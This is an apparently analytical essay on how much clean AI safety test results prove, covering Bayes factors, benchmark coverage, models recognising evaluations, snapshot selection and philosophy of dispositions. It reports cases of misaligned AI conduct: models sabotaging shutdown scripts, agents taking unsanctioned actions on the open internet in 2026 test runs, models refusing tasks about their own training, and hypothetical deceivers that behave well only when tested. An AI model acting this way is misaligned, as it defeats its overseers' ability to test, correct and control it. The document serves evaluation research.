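Kaur develops this approach furthest for AI, in a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and can be checked with a calculator. The paper's "safe" model still does harm, but half as often as the dangerous model, because safety reports most often claim an improvement of that size. The paper divides the probability of the result under the dangerous model by its probability under the safe one, so its ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a Bayes factor of 1.3 in favour of the safe model.

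Comparing two nonzero rates makes a clean run less impressive. If u is the harm rate of the more dangerous model and s that of the safer one, n clean responses favour the safer one by:

Bayes factor = [(1 − s) / (1 − u)]^n

For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean responses give 13.7, compared with 186 when the alternative is a model that never does harm. Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean trials a tester needs to reach a chosen factor B:

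n = ln B / ln[(1 − s) / (1 − u)], which is approximately ln B / (u − s)

At these rates, doubling the odds takes 138 prompts and multiplying them by ten takes 458, so AdvBench is large enough for either. Kaur uses such figures against critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A benchmark of ordinary size provides evidence about harms this common.

Under Kaur's rule, the factor a tester should demand is the loss from releasing a dangerous model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, multiplied by the prior odds that the model is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the odds are even, the tester needs a factor of 100. If a safe model does harm half as often as a dangerous one, that takes 915 clean prompts when the dangerous model's rate is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. A tester who starts with a 20% probability of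 danger, or odds of 1 to 4, needs only a factor of 25. Our 520 clean responses then justify release if "safe" means never doing harm, which gives a factor of 186, but not if it means doing harm half as often, which gives 13.7. Such a tester has to settle what counts as safe before looking at the result.

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds on a given testing budget. Evidence of danger and evidence of safety have separate ceilings. A count of zero is the strongest evidence of safety that a set of prompts can give, so the safety ceiling is the factor for a zero count in the largest test the budget allows. Relabelling or averaging the recorded counts can't raise this ceiling, but a scoring rule that counts borderline answers as hits can, because hits are then more common and finding none is stronger evidence of safety.

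With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, the ceiling drops below 2 when the dangerous model's harm rate is less than about one in 72,000, so even a clean run that uses the whole budget would not double the odds. Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for bigger benchmarks for harms that rare and rely on other kinds of evidence. Whether any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, is that rare remains open, and Kaur does not claim to know.

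The assumed budget is the weakest part of this argument. A developer who could run a million independent prompts would move the boundary to about one in 720,000. Independence may be harder to achieve than volume, though, since a million prompts from the same few templates provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. Kaur also leaves open whether testers who adapt their attacks as they go could get past the limit.

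### A clean run against a single hit

The preprint's most surprising result is that a run with no harmful responses can be stronger evidence than a harmful response. The table converts Kaur's figures for 520 prompts into Bayes factors. Each row compares a dangerous model with one that does harm half as often.

| Dangerous model's rate | No hits | One hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 for the safer model | 6.8 for the safer model |
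| 0.5% | 3.7 for the safer model | 1.8 for the safer model |
| 0.1% | 1.3 for the safer model | 1.5 for the dangerous model |
| 0.01% | 1.03 for the safer model | 1.9 for the dangerous model |

Kaur derives the rate at which the two results carry equal evidence. Here k is the safer model's rate as a fraction of the dangerous one's, so that k is 0.5 in the table:

crossing rate ≈ ln(1/k) / [2n(1 − k)]

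With 520 prompts, a clean run and a single hit are equally strong evidence when the dangerous model's rate is 0.133%, or about one in 750. At that rate, a clean run favours the safer model by a factor of about 1.4, and a single hit favours the dangerous one by the same factor. The clean run is the stronger evidence at higher rates and the weaker at lower ones. This threshold falls as the test grows, so with 100,000 prompts a clean run is the stronger evidence down to a rate of about seven in a million.

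The amount of evidence a single hit carries does not show which model it favours. At twice the crossing rate, one hit leaves the odds unchanged. Above that, it favours the safer model, because the dangerous one would have produced more hits. Kaur finds that a clean run at 1% carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single hit (measured on a logarithmic scale), but both results favour the safer model.

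The result also assumes that the safer model sometimes does harm. If the safer model never does harm, one confirmed hit rules it out, and no clean run can provide evidence as strong as that hit. In the formula, the crossing rate grows without limit as k goes to zero. Kaur's comparison therefore helps someone choosing between a bad rate and a better one, but it doesn't support the idea that a clean run could outweigh a genuine hit as evidence about whether a disposition is absent.

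### Discrimination and positive controls

The same reasoning applies to tests without a fixed list of prompts. Suppose an expert campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then favours the hypothesis that the model is acceptable by a factor of (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.90), or 9. This is the earlier formula with the campaign's two success rates in place of the power and the false positive rate. Two independent failed campaigns give a factor of 81. If dangerous models show the behaviour on 0.1% of an ordinary benchmark's prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%, the benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence as one failed campaign.

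If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the factor for one failure is only 1.5, and five failures in a row give 7.6, less than the single failure above. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failure is no evidence at all. Kaur concludes that attack success rate, the figure red-teamers usually report, is the wrong measure of a test's worth, because it leaves out how often the attack works on models that are acceptable. (These success rates are illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.)

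The strength of a null result as evidence depends on how many times as often the campaign fails against acceptable models as against dangerous ones. Kaur describes the value of a procedure as depending on the gap between its two success rates, which is misleading for a null result. A campaign that succeeds against 99% of dangerous models and 90% of acceptable ones has a gap of nine points, but it fails 10 times as often against acceptable models. For the campaign with a gap of 80 points, that factor was 9.

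A tester can measure how often a procedure works on dangerous models by running it on a positive control, a model already known to have the behaviour or capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to establish, but a tester can substitute the highest plausible figure, which gives a conservative factor.

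A positive control needs enough runs to estimate power precisely. If a procedure succeeds in 18 of 20 runs against the control, the best estimate of its power is 90%, and with no false positives a null result would multiply the odds that the disposition is absent by 10. But the 20 runs are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with power as low as 72%, which would multiply the odds by only about 3.5. The control must also resemble the model under test. If the model under test detects that it is being tested and the control does not, the measured power will be too high.

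### Whether a null result bears on capability

Kaur makes a stronger claim about capability, meaning whether a model could produce a harmful output under any method of elicitation. A run with no harmful outputs is supposed to leave the odds of capability practically unchanged, however many trials it contains, because even a capable model would rarely produce one. By contrast, if the procedure has a 1% chance of producing a false finding, a harmful output that appears to have been reproduced multiplies those odds by about 100.

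The claim about clean runs is too strong. If a capable model would succeed on one trial in 10,000, the Bayes factor for absence is 1.05 after 520 independent failures, much as Kaur says. But it is 20 after 30,000 failures and about 22,000 after 100,000, so a large enough test can be informative even when successes are rare. The factor stays near 1 at any sample size only if a capable model would practically never succeed under the tester's procedure.

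A capable model may never succeed under a given procedure, most obviously when it lacks a tool it needs or is holding back. The tester may not know whether this has happened. If there is an even chance that it has, the factor by which a zero count favors absence cannot rise above 2, however many trials the tester runs. More trials reduce the risk that a capable model failed by bad luck, but not the risk that the tester used the wrong procedure. Kaur's pessimism is close to right in that situation.

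Failure is stronger evidence that a capability is absent when elicitation is better. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%. If other capable models would do about as well, one failure favors absence by a factor of 1.05 with the weaker software and 3.4 with the better software. About 24 failures on separate cases with the weaker software would provide as much evidence as one with the better software. Kaur's own recommendation of positive controls presupposes something like this, because there would be little point in measuring how often a procedure succeeds on a capable model if its failures could never count against capability.

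### Years without a plot to take over

Some optimists about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend) apply this reasoning to scheming, the disposition that worries people most. The old fear is that a model rewarded for success in training will develop its own goals and, if it is capable enough, scheme to take control, since control helps with almost any goal. The optimists argue that by late 2025 researchers had spent years studying models' behavior and their chain of thought, the working that many models write before an answer. In that time, they say, researchers had seen models cheat at programming tasks and admit it in their chain of thought, but had never seen one scheming to take over the world. They reason that a model that writes down its minor misconduct would probably have written down a plan to take control too.

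The optimists are right that the record of null results should lower anyone's credence that the model is scheming. It should do so at least a little if a scheming model was at all more likely than an innocent one to show signs of it. Someone whose credence hasn't changed must hold that the two would have looked exactly alike under all of that scrutiny, which is a strong claim that needs its own defence.

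How far credence should fall again depends on power. Suppose someone began with a 20% credence that such a disposition exists in the models so far. If the disposition, were it present, would have had a 90% chance of coming to light by now, their credence should fall to about 2%. With a 50% chance it should fall to 11%, and with a 10% chance only to 18%.

Those who remain worried think there is a low probability that a model disposed to take over would have shown it by now. They argue that takeover would be a hopeless plan for a model that still makes elementary mistakes as an agent, so the model might have had no occasion to consider it. They compare it to a chess program, which does not steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to tell which endgames are good. The optimists reply that current models know the arguments for seizing power from their training data, program and do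 mathematics at a professional level, and should at least have entertained the idea if they cared about it. Neither side has measured this probability, and no one has a positive control for a wish to take over the world, so estimates of the power range from very low to very high depending on people's theories of how such a wish would develop.

Repeated null results are weaker evidence of absence when the searches share a reason for failing. Null results from ten independent searches, each with 20% power and no false positives, would together multiply the odds that the disposition is absent by 9.3. If all ten searches would miss the disposition for the same reason, such as models not yet being capable enough to act on it, they multiply the odds by only 1.25, the same as one search. Years of null results from similar tests on similar models probably give a factor somewhere between the two.

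Whether the count is zero also depends on which behavior is counted. A search for plans to take over the world had found none, but in some experiments models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, and a few did so after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The optimists answer that many of these experiments gave ambiguous instructions and that most models complied once the instructions were clear. Even so, anyone who counts resistance to shutdown as a sign of the disposition does not have a zero count to reason from.

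The record also covers only the models that were tested. If scheming appears only in more capable models, as those worried about it argue, finding none in weaker models does not rule it out in stronger ones. But this argument weakens with each more capable model that shows no sign of scheming, because the theory implies that such a model was more likely to show it, unless greater ability also makes models better at hiding it.

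## The view that clean tests may not carry over to use

A model disposed to do harm can still be likely to pass a test if the test differs from real use in a way that affects the behaviour. People who stress this accept the arithmetic behind the 0.57% bound and the Bayes factor, but they object that both describe the model under test, while anyone relying on the result wants to know about the model in use.

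The standard example is Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that detected an emissions test and switched to a low-emission mode until the test was over. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use the case in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to show that the worry doesn't depend on a machine having desires or understanding. The cars did run clean in the laboratory, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would have given the same result.

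An AI model can behave differently in use than in a test because people send it inputs the test left out, because it recognises the test, or because the developer used the test to choose which version to release.

### Inputs that the test left out

Suppose the requests people might send a model fall into two groups. The model never does harm in response to the first group, which includes nearly all short requests, and always does harm in response to the second, which might be requests that come late in a long working session. If one test prompt in 100,000 belongs to the second group, all 520 test responses will be clean 99.5% of the time. The true rate of harm on the test distribution is then 0.001%, so the 0.57% bound is correct. But if one request in five belongs to the second group in actual use, the rate of harm in use is 20%.

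Kaur argues more generally that a zero count on one distribution does not, by itself, put an upper limit on the rate in another, because the harmful region can be arbitrarily rare in the test and arbitrarily common in use. To get a limit, the tester has to add a linking assumption, a claim about how the two distributions are related.

One such assumption is that no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test. Each kind then contributes at most k times as much harm in use as it does in the test, and so:

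rate in use ≤ k × rate in test

If k is 10, a bound of 0.57% on the test distribution becomes 5.7% in use. In the two-region example, k is 20,000, so the bound is far above 100% and rules nothing out. If the test omits some kind of prompt entirely, no value of k is large enough.

A tester could assume instead that the test is harder than real use. Every prompt in AdvBench asks for something harmful, and most users never send such a request, so a model that refuses all 520 prompts probably does even less harm per request in ordinary use. This assumption is reasonable for harm that users request but much less so for unrequested harm, such as an agent deleting files it was told to keep, because AdvBench includes no tasks where that could happen.

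Kaur also measured how different the two distributions are by comparing prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Average similarity based on shared words was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between them and the real queries. Using a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055. On two further measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as they were from the real queries, and Kaur concludes that even together they can't stand in for ordinary traffic.

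The comparison is limited, partly because the items in any collection on a single theme will resemble each other more than they resemble a broad sample of conversation. Different wording also doesn't prove that the model would behave differently. And as Kaur stresses, LMSYS-Chat-1M records ordinary use, so the result doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the real attacks their designers were trying to imitate. Finding out would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none, and thinks the field should build one before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

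A tester can also check a linking assumption. Kaur recommends reporting whether the model still refuses when someone rewords a request, and how much worse it does against kinds of attack not in the test. Another approach is to draw the test from real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers took the opening parts of real conversations, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next response. This brings k close to 1 for the kinds of conversation people already have, but it can't cover the kinds they will have only once more capable models exist.

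### When the model can tell a test from use

Matching the inputs is not enough if the model can still recognise the test. Kovařík and colleagues consider a company that has built a coding assistant and fears that it might put security flaws into users' code. The company runs 1,000 tests and will deploy the assistant only if none shows a flaw. It expects 10,000 uses. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it prefers to produce flawed code in use.

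Suppose that a misaligned assistant would produce flawed code 1% of the time, in tests and in use alike. It would pass all 1,000 tests with a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. A clean run therefore takes the odds of misalignment from even to below 1 in 20,000. (If the company were that unlucky, it could expect about 100 flaws in the 10,000 uses.)

If the assistant can always tell tests from real use, a misaligned one could pass every test, just as an aligned one would. The Bayes factor would then be 1, so the odds would still be even after 1,000 tests or a million.

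A company will rarely know which of these situations it is in. Say there is a probability q that a misaligned assistant would behave well in every test, and that otherwise it would produce flaws at the 1% rate. The probability that it passes n tests is q + (1 − q) × 0.99^n, and the Bayes factor for absence is 1 divided by that probability.

| Chance that a misaligned assistant behaves well in every test | Bayes factor after 100 clean tests | After 1,000 | After any number |
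|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 23,000 | No limit |
| 1% | 2.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The factor can never exceed 1/q. If a company puts q at 10%, the limit is 10, and the first 1,000 tests nearly reach it. The factor can reach 23,000 only if the company is practically certain that the assistant can't tell tests from real use. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. If a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is under test, no combination of tests can reveal more about the model than that policy does.

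Clean tests lose less of their value if a misaligned assistant recognises only some of them. If it recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, its rate of flaws under test drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 1,000 clean tests still favour alignment by a factor of 150. If it recognises 90% of them, the factor is 2.7, and at 99% it is 1.1. These figures assume that the assistant treats every test it doesn't recognise as real use. Kovařík and colleagues also look at cases where the assistant is unsure whether it is being tested. The value of extra tests then depends on details that the company may not know, and in some cases extra tests add nothing.

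The company is in a much better position if the assistant can't tell tests from use at all, because then it must have the same rate of flaws in both. Testing will probably catch a high rate, and a low rate does little damage. For a misaligned assistant with a rate of p, the expected number of flaws that reach users is the chance of passing multiplied by the number of flaws in use:

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

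The expected damage is greatest when p is about one in 1,000. At that rate a misaligned assistant passes 37% of the time and, if it passes, produces about 10 flaws in 10,000 uses, so the expected damage from each misaligned assistant is below four flaws. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into the formula, which implies that enough tests could make the harm as small as anyone likes. In reality, the assistant may sometimes be sure that it is in use, and some flawed code will get past the people who check it.

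A model's behaviour can depend on the test even if the model isn't scheming. Santos-Grueiro separates two kinds of dependence, which look the same to the tester. In incidental dependence, the model has learned to behave well in settings like those of a test but not reliably elsewhere. In strategic dependence, behaving differently serves some objective.

### Honest models and two kinds of deceiver

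So far the disposition has been treated as either present or absent, but some forms of it are much easier to detect than others. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest, a deceiver that the test would catch, or a deceiver that the test would miss. If the test finds no deception, it rules out the detectable deceiver, and the probability of each of the other two rises from a third to a half.

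This is consistent with the rule that if a positive result would be evidence for something, a null result must be evidence against it. The null result lowers the probability that the model is a deceiver of either kind from two-thirds to a half. It raises the probability that the model is an undetectable deceiver, but a positive result would have been evidence against that, cutting the probability to zero.

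The same thing happens with less alarming numbers. Someone might start with an 80% probability that the model is honest, 15% that it is a detectable deceiver and 5% that it is an undetectable one. After a null result, the probability of honesty rises to 94% and that of an undetectable deceiver to 6%. The overall risk of deception falls from 20% to about 6%, but an honest model is 16 times as likely as an undetectable deceiver both before and after the test.

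How reassuring this is depends on how much harm each kind of deceiver would do. If both would do the same amount, the null result removes most of the expected harm. If an undetectable deceiver would do a hundred times as much harm as a detectable one, the null result raises expected harm by about 14%. Nearly all of the expected harm already came from the undetectable deceiver, and the test ruled out only the less harmful kind.

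Results from other models can help testers distinguish an honest model from one that hides its deception well. If testers keep catching moderately capable models in deception and then a more capable one passes, it may just be better at hiding. If models at every level of ability have passed, that explanation is less plausible, though it could still be true if the ability to deceive undetected appears suddenly.

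### When the test chooses the model

Developers can also make a clean result almost inevitable by the way they use a test. Critics of Anthropic's 2025 assessment of Claude Opus 4 made this argument. As they understood the process, Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training, used the results to guide further training, and released a snapshot once enough of the tests came out clean. Any model released this way will have passed, whether it is well behaved, has learned to behave well only in cases like those in the tests, or is a capable deceiver. The critics asked whether a deceptive model would have produced the same published results, in other words whether the Bayes factor is 1.

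Choosing which snapshot to release by its test result can remove most of the evidence that a pass would provide. Suppose, for illustration, that every snapshot has a certain disposition, that the test catches it 80% of the time, and that results for different snapshots are independent. A snapshot chosen in advance would pass 20% of the time, so a pass would favour absence by a factor of 5. But if the developer tests up to 20 snapshots and releases the first one that passes, it has a 98.8% chance of finding one, and the factor is only 1.01. A reader could draw the right conclusion if told about the earlier failures, but not from the final result alone. A pass on a fresh test that played no part in the choice would bring the factor back up to 5.

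This calculation leaves out the possibility that training works. When a developer finds a fault and trains the model not to show it, the training may remove the disposition, in which case the next clean result correctly reflects its absence, or it may remove only the symptoms that the test detects. The test that guided the training is a poor way to tell which has happened, just as a pupil's marks on questions the teacher has already gone through are a poor measure of how well the pupil knows the subject.

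People who had worked on the assessment disputed the critics' description. They said they had not trained the model hard against the assessment, and that much of it was improvised probing rather than a fixed set of tests. They said they had not kept testing and training strictly separate, but had given less weight to tests that had influenced training. They also argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some stage of its training, for instance by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests.

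That last argument is about the power to detect deception, and it has some force because a model would have to deceive well from early in training to avoid ever slipping. But it helps only if the slips would have remained after training for the team to notice, and the critics were worried about a case in which training removes the slips and leaves the disposition. The team conceded that improvised probing only postpones the problem, since a developer who trains until the best available probing finds nothing has also selected for a model that passes that probing. The team had not offered the assessment as proof of safety, and it based its case for release on the model's limited capabilities.

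### How well models recognise tests

Researchers can count how often models mention, in their reasoning or answers, that they may be under test, and models often do. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rises from 20% to 80% during training. These counts give only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

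Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore asked models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They showed each model transcripts of both kinds from a suite of 746 and asked several questions about each one. They chose the questions that worked best for each model, since a fixed set would have underestimated how well some models could tell the two kinds apart. The score is the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

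Across 12 models, scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest. If that trend continues, null results from recognisable tests will become less informative with each generation, and testers can't assume that a method that was good enough for an older model will work for a newer one.

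A score of 0.89 is still well short of the perfect recognition that would make a null result worthless. The model was also asked to look for tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the score as a ceiling, reasoning that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This holds only if models answer the question honestly, which the researchers say nobody has tested. The score also depends on which real transcripts the tests are compared with. Models from all three companies tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model had written the conversation accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings.

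It is harder to establish whether models act on what they recognise. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite experiments by several groups, including Anthropic, in which altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test changed the model's safety-relevant behaviour. So recognition affects behaviour in at least some models, though it needn't always make them look better. A model might behave worse in a test it recognises because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. The test would then exaggerate the danger, and a null result would be stronger evidence than it seemed.

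### A search for research sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published a null result along with checks on how realistic its tests were. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it was assigned to help monitor or change an AI model's behaviour and had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. The researchers varied the aim of the research, the type of work, whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. They found no confirmed sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, or OpenAI's GPT-5.

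The count was zero only after people had read some of the transcripts. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, and reviewers read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms, mostly because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing a task in a less than ideal way. Reading flagged runs can't uncover sabotage that the grader missed, and Souly and colleagues found the grader hard to tune with no confirmed cases to learn from. They describe no positive control, so readers have no measured power from which to calculate a Bayes factor. Their text also doesn't give the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate an upper bound.

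The work on realism is more thorough. Souly and colleagues adapted Petri, the Anthropic tool, to simulate Claude Code, a coding assistant, as an AI company might use it internally. To check the simulation, they summarised tasks from records of AISI staff using Claude Code and had models do the same tasks inside it. They then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But every model they asked could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. Souly and colleagues conclude that the simulated surroundings now provide few clues, and that models can still recognise the tests by the nature of the tasks.

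They also argue that this matters less than it might. If a model suspects a test whenever it gets a task of this kind, it will also suspect one in real use, and should behave in the same way. The test would then still represent use on those tasks. This argument holds as long as nothing else about real use would remove the suspicion, which a simulation can't easily establish.

Without any prompting, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 26.5% of cases, and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. Sonnet 4.5's figures are well below the 80% in Anthropic's system card, but they come from different tests, and this rate, like any other, depends on the test distribution. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested. This null result is particularly weak because Souly and colleagues could not read GPT-5's reasoning, where such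 a remark would most likely appear.

Selection also affected this study. The AI model running the simulation could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again if the model under test refused a task or mentioned testing. The final versions of conversations therefore contain fewer mentions of testing than the full set. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the AI running the simulation may have missed suspicion in some final versions, though they expect this effect to be small. To guard against the problem, they also report results across all versions of each conversation.

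The pre-release Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused tasks outright, in some cases because they did not think they should take part in their own training. An open refusal isn't sabotage, but it leaves the model no opportunity to sabotage the task. Runs that ended in refusal are therefore weaker evidence that the model has no disposition to sabotage than runs in which it did the work.

AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter account that covers only the three Claude models, calls the result encouraging initial evidence. It adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that the method might not catch this. That assessment is fair, because the study is evidence against these models readily sabotaging safety research when they get the chance, but much weaker evidence against their doing so rarely or only in circumstances the simulation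 did not reproduce.

### The July 2026 runs

AISI's August 2026 *Incident Report* describes very different results from 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, spread over seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent took unsanctioned action on the open internet, directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused real harm, but it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly without specific prompting.

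Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all, and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had no such runs among the remaining 44, but they averaged only about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as 28%. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because most of the actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity and some later runs used what an earlier one had left behind. Nine in 43 is therefore a poor guide to the rate in a fresh set of runs.

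These findings do not contradict the earlier null result, in which four models did not sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios. The two models that misbehaved in the later runs were newer, and their task was hacking rather than research. AISI counted actions outside the test's limits, not work that a model had secretly done badly. The models reached the real internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task within the rules, although in others the agent broke the rules even with everything it needed. Any one of these differences could stop a result from carrying over.

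The later runs do contradict a looser reading of the earlier study, in which "no sabotage" means that advanced models can be trusted to stay within their limits. Someone who had read the result that way would have been badly prepared for Mythos 5. Souly and colleagues had not claimed this, and they named other routes to harm that they hadn't tested.

How the behaviour was discovered also matters for interpreting other null results. The challenge was meant to measure hacking ability, and the institute's security team noticed unusual network traffic. If nobody had noticed, AISI might have published the scores without mentioning misconduct, and readers might have assumed there was none. AISI is now reviewing its past evaluations in case similar behaviour went unnoticed.

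Outside experts disagree about what the runs mean. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute mostly attributes the result to the set-up, in which people asked an AI system to hack and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming in AI models, says we should take the incident extremely seriously. He points out that agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes when those looked useful, even though the developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing it. Both could accept that these models tend to take such routes when the task is hard and the restraints are few. They disagree about how much the conditions caused the behaviour, and so about how much of it to expect under other conditions.

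Doubts about whether test results carry over to use thus apply to positive results as well as null ones. OpenAI responded that the test conditions do not reflect ordinary use. AISI agrees, and says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Anyone who discounts the July runs for these reasons should be just as ready to discount a clean result from an unusual test. The runs do prove that these models can behave this way under some conditions, however much the test differs from ordinary use. AISI also says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but the strength of this null result depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked.

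## What it means for a model to lack a disposition or a capability

Whether Mythos 5 is disposed to break out of a test, or merely did so in an unusual set-up, depends partly on what "disposed" means. The definition also matters for null results, because people who disagree about how strongly 520 clean responses support the claim that a model has no disposition to do harm may mean different things by "disposition". Philosophers have been trying to define dispositions since at least the 1920s, mostly using glasses and electrical wires as examples, and some of the problems they found also arise for language models.

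### The simple conditional analysis

The most natural definition is a conditional one:

x is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if x would do M if C came about.

On this definition, a glass is fragile if hitting it would break it. A glass that nobody ever hits can still be fragile, just as a model can be disposed to sabotage a company's code when it learns it will be replaced, even if nobody ever plans to replace it. Philosophers call this definition the simple conditional analysis, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Ryle, Goodman and Quine all endorsed it.

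To use the definition, we have to specify C and M, and everyday words are rarely precise enough to do this. Hitting a glass is an obvious test of fragility, but it is less clear whether twisting it counts, or whether a house of cards shows its fragility by collapsing. Words like "deceptive" and "harmful" are much less precise. In the running example, C is a plain request in English for something harmful, and M is a harmful response.

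If the simple conditional analysis were correct, a single trial could prove that a disposition is absent. The tester would bring about C, and if the model didn't do M, it would lack the disposition to do M. The counterexamples show why testing is harder than that.

### Finks and masks

A finkish disposition is one that would vanish as soon as someone tested it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device, called an electro-fink, that makes the wire dead the instant a conductor touches it. The wire is live as long as nothing touches it, but it would not conduct electricity if something did. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, describes a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and will cast a spell to toughen it the moment anyone hits it. Lewis argues that the glass is fragile until then, because it is exactly like the other fragile glasses from the same production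 line.

Lewis repairs the analysis by referring to whatever it is in the object that produces the behaviour. In a simplified form, his definition is:

x is disposed to do M in C if and only if x has an intrinsic property B such that, if C came about and x kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause x to do M.

An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings are like. For the glass, B is presumably its molecular structure. The glass would break if it kept that structure when someone hit it, so it counts as fragile despite the sorcerer. (The full version also requires B to be everything that the object itself contributes to the result. Otherwise, a glass with only part of what it needs to break would count as fragile if it would gain the rest on being hit.)

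Finks apply to language models mostly by analogy. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally stay the same while it answers, so a test prompt can't remove a disposition that depends on them. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test is still disposed to misbehave when it sees no sign of one, so it isn't finkish either. The tester never creates the condition in which it would misbehave. A real fink would have to change the model at the moment of testing, much as Volkswagen's software changed how the engine ran. A company could do something similar by passing suspicious requests to a different model, but then the company's service would lose the disposition while the original model kept it.

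A mask prevents a behaviour without removing the disposition, as packing material stops a fragile glass from breaking. Companies often put filters around a model, and these act as masks by blocking harmful answers before they reach the user. If a tester sends 520 prompts to such a service and sees no harmful responses, the model may have refused, or it may have written harmful answers that the filter blocked. AISI removed this kind of mask when it switched off the developers' misuse filters for its July 2026 runs.

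Lewis's repair has trouble with masks, because a glass in packing material keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break. He suggests describing the condition more fully, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing. He suspects that the choice between this description and talk of masking is only book-keeping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension with his treatment of the sorcerer's glass. An unwrapped duplicate is disposed to break when struck, so if dispositions are intrinsic, the wrapped glass must be too.

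A tester can avoid this dispute by stating the test conditions. If a model gives no harmful responses to a set of prompts with its filter on, that is direct evidence of how the filtered model responds to those prompts, but not of how the model would respond without the filter.

Besides the misleading zeros that masks produce, a test can give misleading hits when the behaviour appears without the disposition, which philosophers call mimicking. Lewis describes a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a Hater of Styrofoam who tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. The dish ends up broken even though it is hardly fragile. Similarly, a model that misunderstands its task may fail to report a problem and so appear to be hiding it.

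### Dispositions that may not show

Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, argues that the simple conditional analysis fails in much more ordinary cases. A minkish disposition is one that a thing has even though it might not display it when the condition comes about (the "mi" is meant to suggest "might"). This can happen because the response depends on chance. A fragile glass with a 90% chance of breaking when hit may survive a blow, but it was still fragile. It can also happen because the condition is unspecific. If a fragile glass has one strong spot, a blow there won't break it.

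Changing "would break" to "would probably break" doesn't solve the problem, because a blow to the strong spot would probably not break the glass. Hájek argues that Lewis's repair fails too, since nothing can cause a breaking that doesn't happen. Lewis and Hájek also disagree about finks. Hájek accepts that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but denies that it is disposed to break when someone hits it, because the sorcerer will make sure that it doesn't.

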